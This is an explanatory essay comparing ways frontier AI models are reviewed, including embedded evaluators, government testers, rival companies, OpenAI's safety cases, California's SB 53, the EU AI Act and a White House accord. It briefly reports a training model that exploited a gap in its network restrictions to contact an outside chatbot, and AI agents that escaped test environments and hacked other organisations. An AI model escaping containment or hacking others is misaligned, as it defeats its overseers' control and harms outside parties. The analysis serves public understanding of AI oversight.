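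An evaluator that refuses payment still needs the company to invite it back, so it isn't fully independent. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has closer ties to OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire's main audience in the pilot is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing an open-weight model, OpenAI asked it to delete a reference to differences between a published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR agreed and kept all its conclusions. The deletion was small, but it removed information about changes to a paper that a journal's published referee reports would often reveal.

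### Government testers and rival companies

The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests models before release. It doesn't depend on AI companies for its budget, and a government can more easily handle secret information about weapons. But the tests depend on developers' cooperation, and the institute can't block a release.

Rival companies have the skill to test each other's models and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's o3 model came out as better aligned than a Claude model, meaning that it behaved more as its developers intended, a result Anthropic had no commercial reason to welcome. But a company is unlikely to show a rival its training records, and each may test the other leniently because it will be tested in turn.

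### OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a company claims that a model can't reach the internet during training, its safety case might include the network's design, the results of attempts to break out, and monitoring records. A reviewer can challenge each part separately.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

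OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 describes an incident that shows why a review only before public release would be too late. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI says it can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

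Companies' own safety reviews can stop a release, which no journal can do, but they are closer to internal clearance than to peer review. The decision stays inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and the board's safety committee oversees the decisions. The people who decide have much to gain from a launch, and the public sees mainly a system card.

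### What California and Europe can demand

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. Those developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved.

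In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its model card, which broke a promise but no law. Doing the same with a covered model today could be illegal.

SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. Companies can remove trade secrets from what they publish, though they must explain the cuts as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

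OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. It covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight.

The European Union's AI Act goes much further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

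For a company whose lead over its rivals is worth $50 million a month, one maximum penalty in California, about $1 million, would cost as much as a 14-hour delay. If the same company has annual sales of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, as much as a 30-month delay. The company should take the European threat much more seriously if it expects the Commission to act.

So far the Commission has not fined OpenAI or Anthropic. It sent both companies requests for information in October, after their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

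The case may depend on an exemption for research. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them. If those lawyers are right, the Commission has much more power over finished products than over the experiments in which both escapes occurred.

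### The White House Accord

The American government has chosen a gentler approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice-president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

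The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company now has until 31 December to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

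The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish, and its list of deadlines doesn't mention publishing their findings. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive the report in 2028 and still have met its commitment. OpenAI has presented its embedded evaluators as part of meeting the accord, so some companies may mostly be relabeling work they had already planned.

### How they compare with a journal

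| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Public report? | Can it stop a release? | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | The editor | The paper and what the authors add | Sometimes | No | The paper |
| Embedded evaluator | The company, by agreement with the evaluator | Some internal models, records and staff | Yes, after cuts | No | Reputation |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government, if the company cooperates | Models, sometimes before release | In part | No | Goodwill with a government |
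| Rival company | The two companies | Mainly models, not training records | Yes, in 2025 | No | Very little |
| OpenAI's safety review | OpenAI | Potentially all its records | Mainly a system card | Yes | The launch, if managers hold firm |
| SB 53 | Nobody, since it requires no reviewer | Does not apply | The company's own report, after cuts | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Documents and models, on demand | Not necessarily | Yes, in the EU | Up to 3% of yearly sales |
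| White House Accord | The company | Not specified | Not specified | No | Goodwill with the White House |

Companies chose or invited most of the reviewers who have the best access. The Commission is the exception, but it has not yet shown how it will use its powers.

### Testing one claim

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, which is similar to a system card but longer, and wrote in it that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the definition of that threshold as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where the speed-up plausibly comes from AI and not from extra computing power or other inputs.

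Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was probably lower, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in that version.

A journal referee could have asked for the figures behind the claim, but Anthropic could have withdrawn the paper instead. Testers at the UK institute or a rival company could measure how good Claude is, but they would need Anthropic's records to tell how much of its progress was due to AI. Anthropic's own reviewers had those records, but their doubts appeared only in the private version.

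METR came closest to disproving the claim. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. In a separate study of the company's progress up to October, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of AI abilities were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

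The second half of the definition leaves more room for argument. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If progress had exactly doubled, AI's contribution alone would have raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

times the old one. Whether that crosses the threshold depends on how strictly one reads "plausibly" in the policy. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, thinks Anthropic has crossed it.

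California's attorney general could demand the private version, since SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith, and Anthropic's best estimate was below two. The European Commission could ask for the same document and appoint experts to examine it, though the public might never see their findings. An auditor hired under the White House Accord could check the claim only if Anthropic included it in the audit.

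Investors may also have had some influence. In early November Anthropic told them in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies have good reason to be candid in such filings because they can face expensive lawsuits if they mislead investors. But the filing came about three months after the risk report, so the new wording may simply reflect faster progress.

### Would a strong law make academic norms unnecessary?

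Some advocates want the law to require disclosure and outside review, rather than relying on companies' goodwill. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that Congress should make outside evaluation mandatory. OpenAI also supports mandatory national safety rules, as well as California bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors. Under such laws, a regulator could demand documents even from a company that doesn't care about scientific esteem or want to publish papers, and could punish it for refusing. Drug companies similarly faced a legal duty to post trial results even when they had no interest in publishing them in a journal.

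The opposing view is that a law can give regulators access to a company's files but can't supply people who know what to look for. Regulators already get expertise from outside. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on these models, and works with the UK institute. The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts.

METR's review of Anthropic also relied on methods from public research. METR measured the company's progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which an outside research group developed. The lower estimate of 1.4 came from adding other developers' models. An auditor with only Anthropic's files, and no public research to compare them with, would have missed one of the best reasons to doubt the higher estimate.

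The case for law is strongest for disclosure. SB 53 can make a company publish its risk assessment on time even if no scientist would think less of it for being late. An open research community seems better than law at checking whether the assessment is true. Anthropic said of its exchange with OpenAI that no single team could explore every useful way to test a model. If most evaluation were done under confidentiality agreements, evaluators could repeat one another's mistakes for years without anyone outside noticing.

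Confidential evaluation and open research can support each other if evaluators publish as much of their method as they can. Transluce plans to document its working conditions at OpenAI using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum and to continue its fully public research. A law could similarly require every auditor to publish its tests, list the requests that the company refused, and give the unpublished evidence to a second team that the company did not choose.
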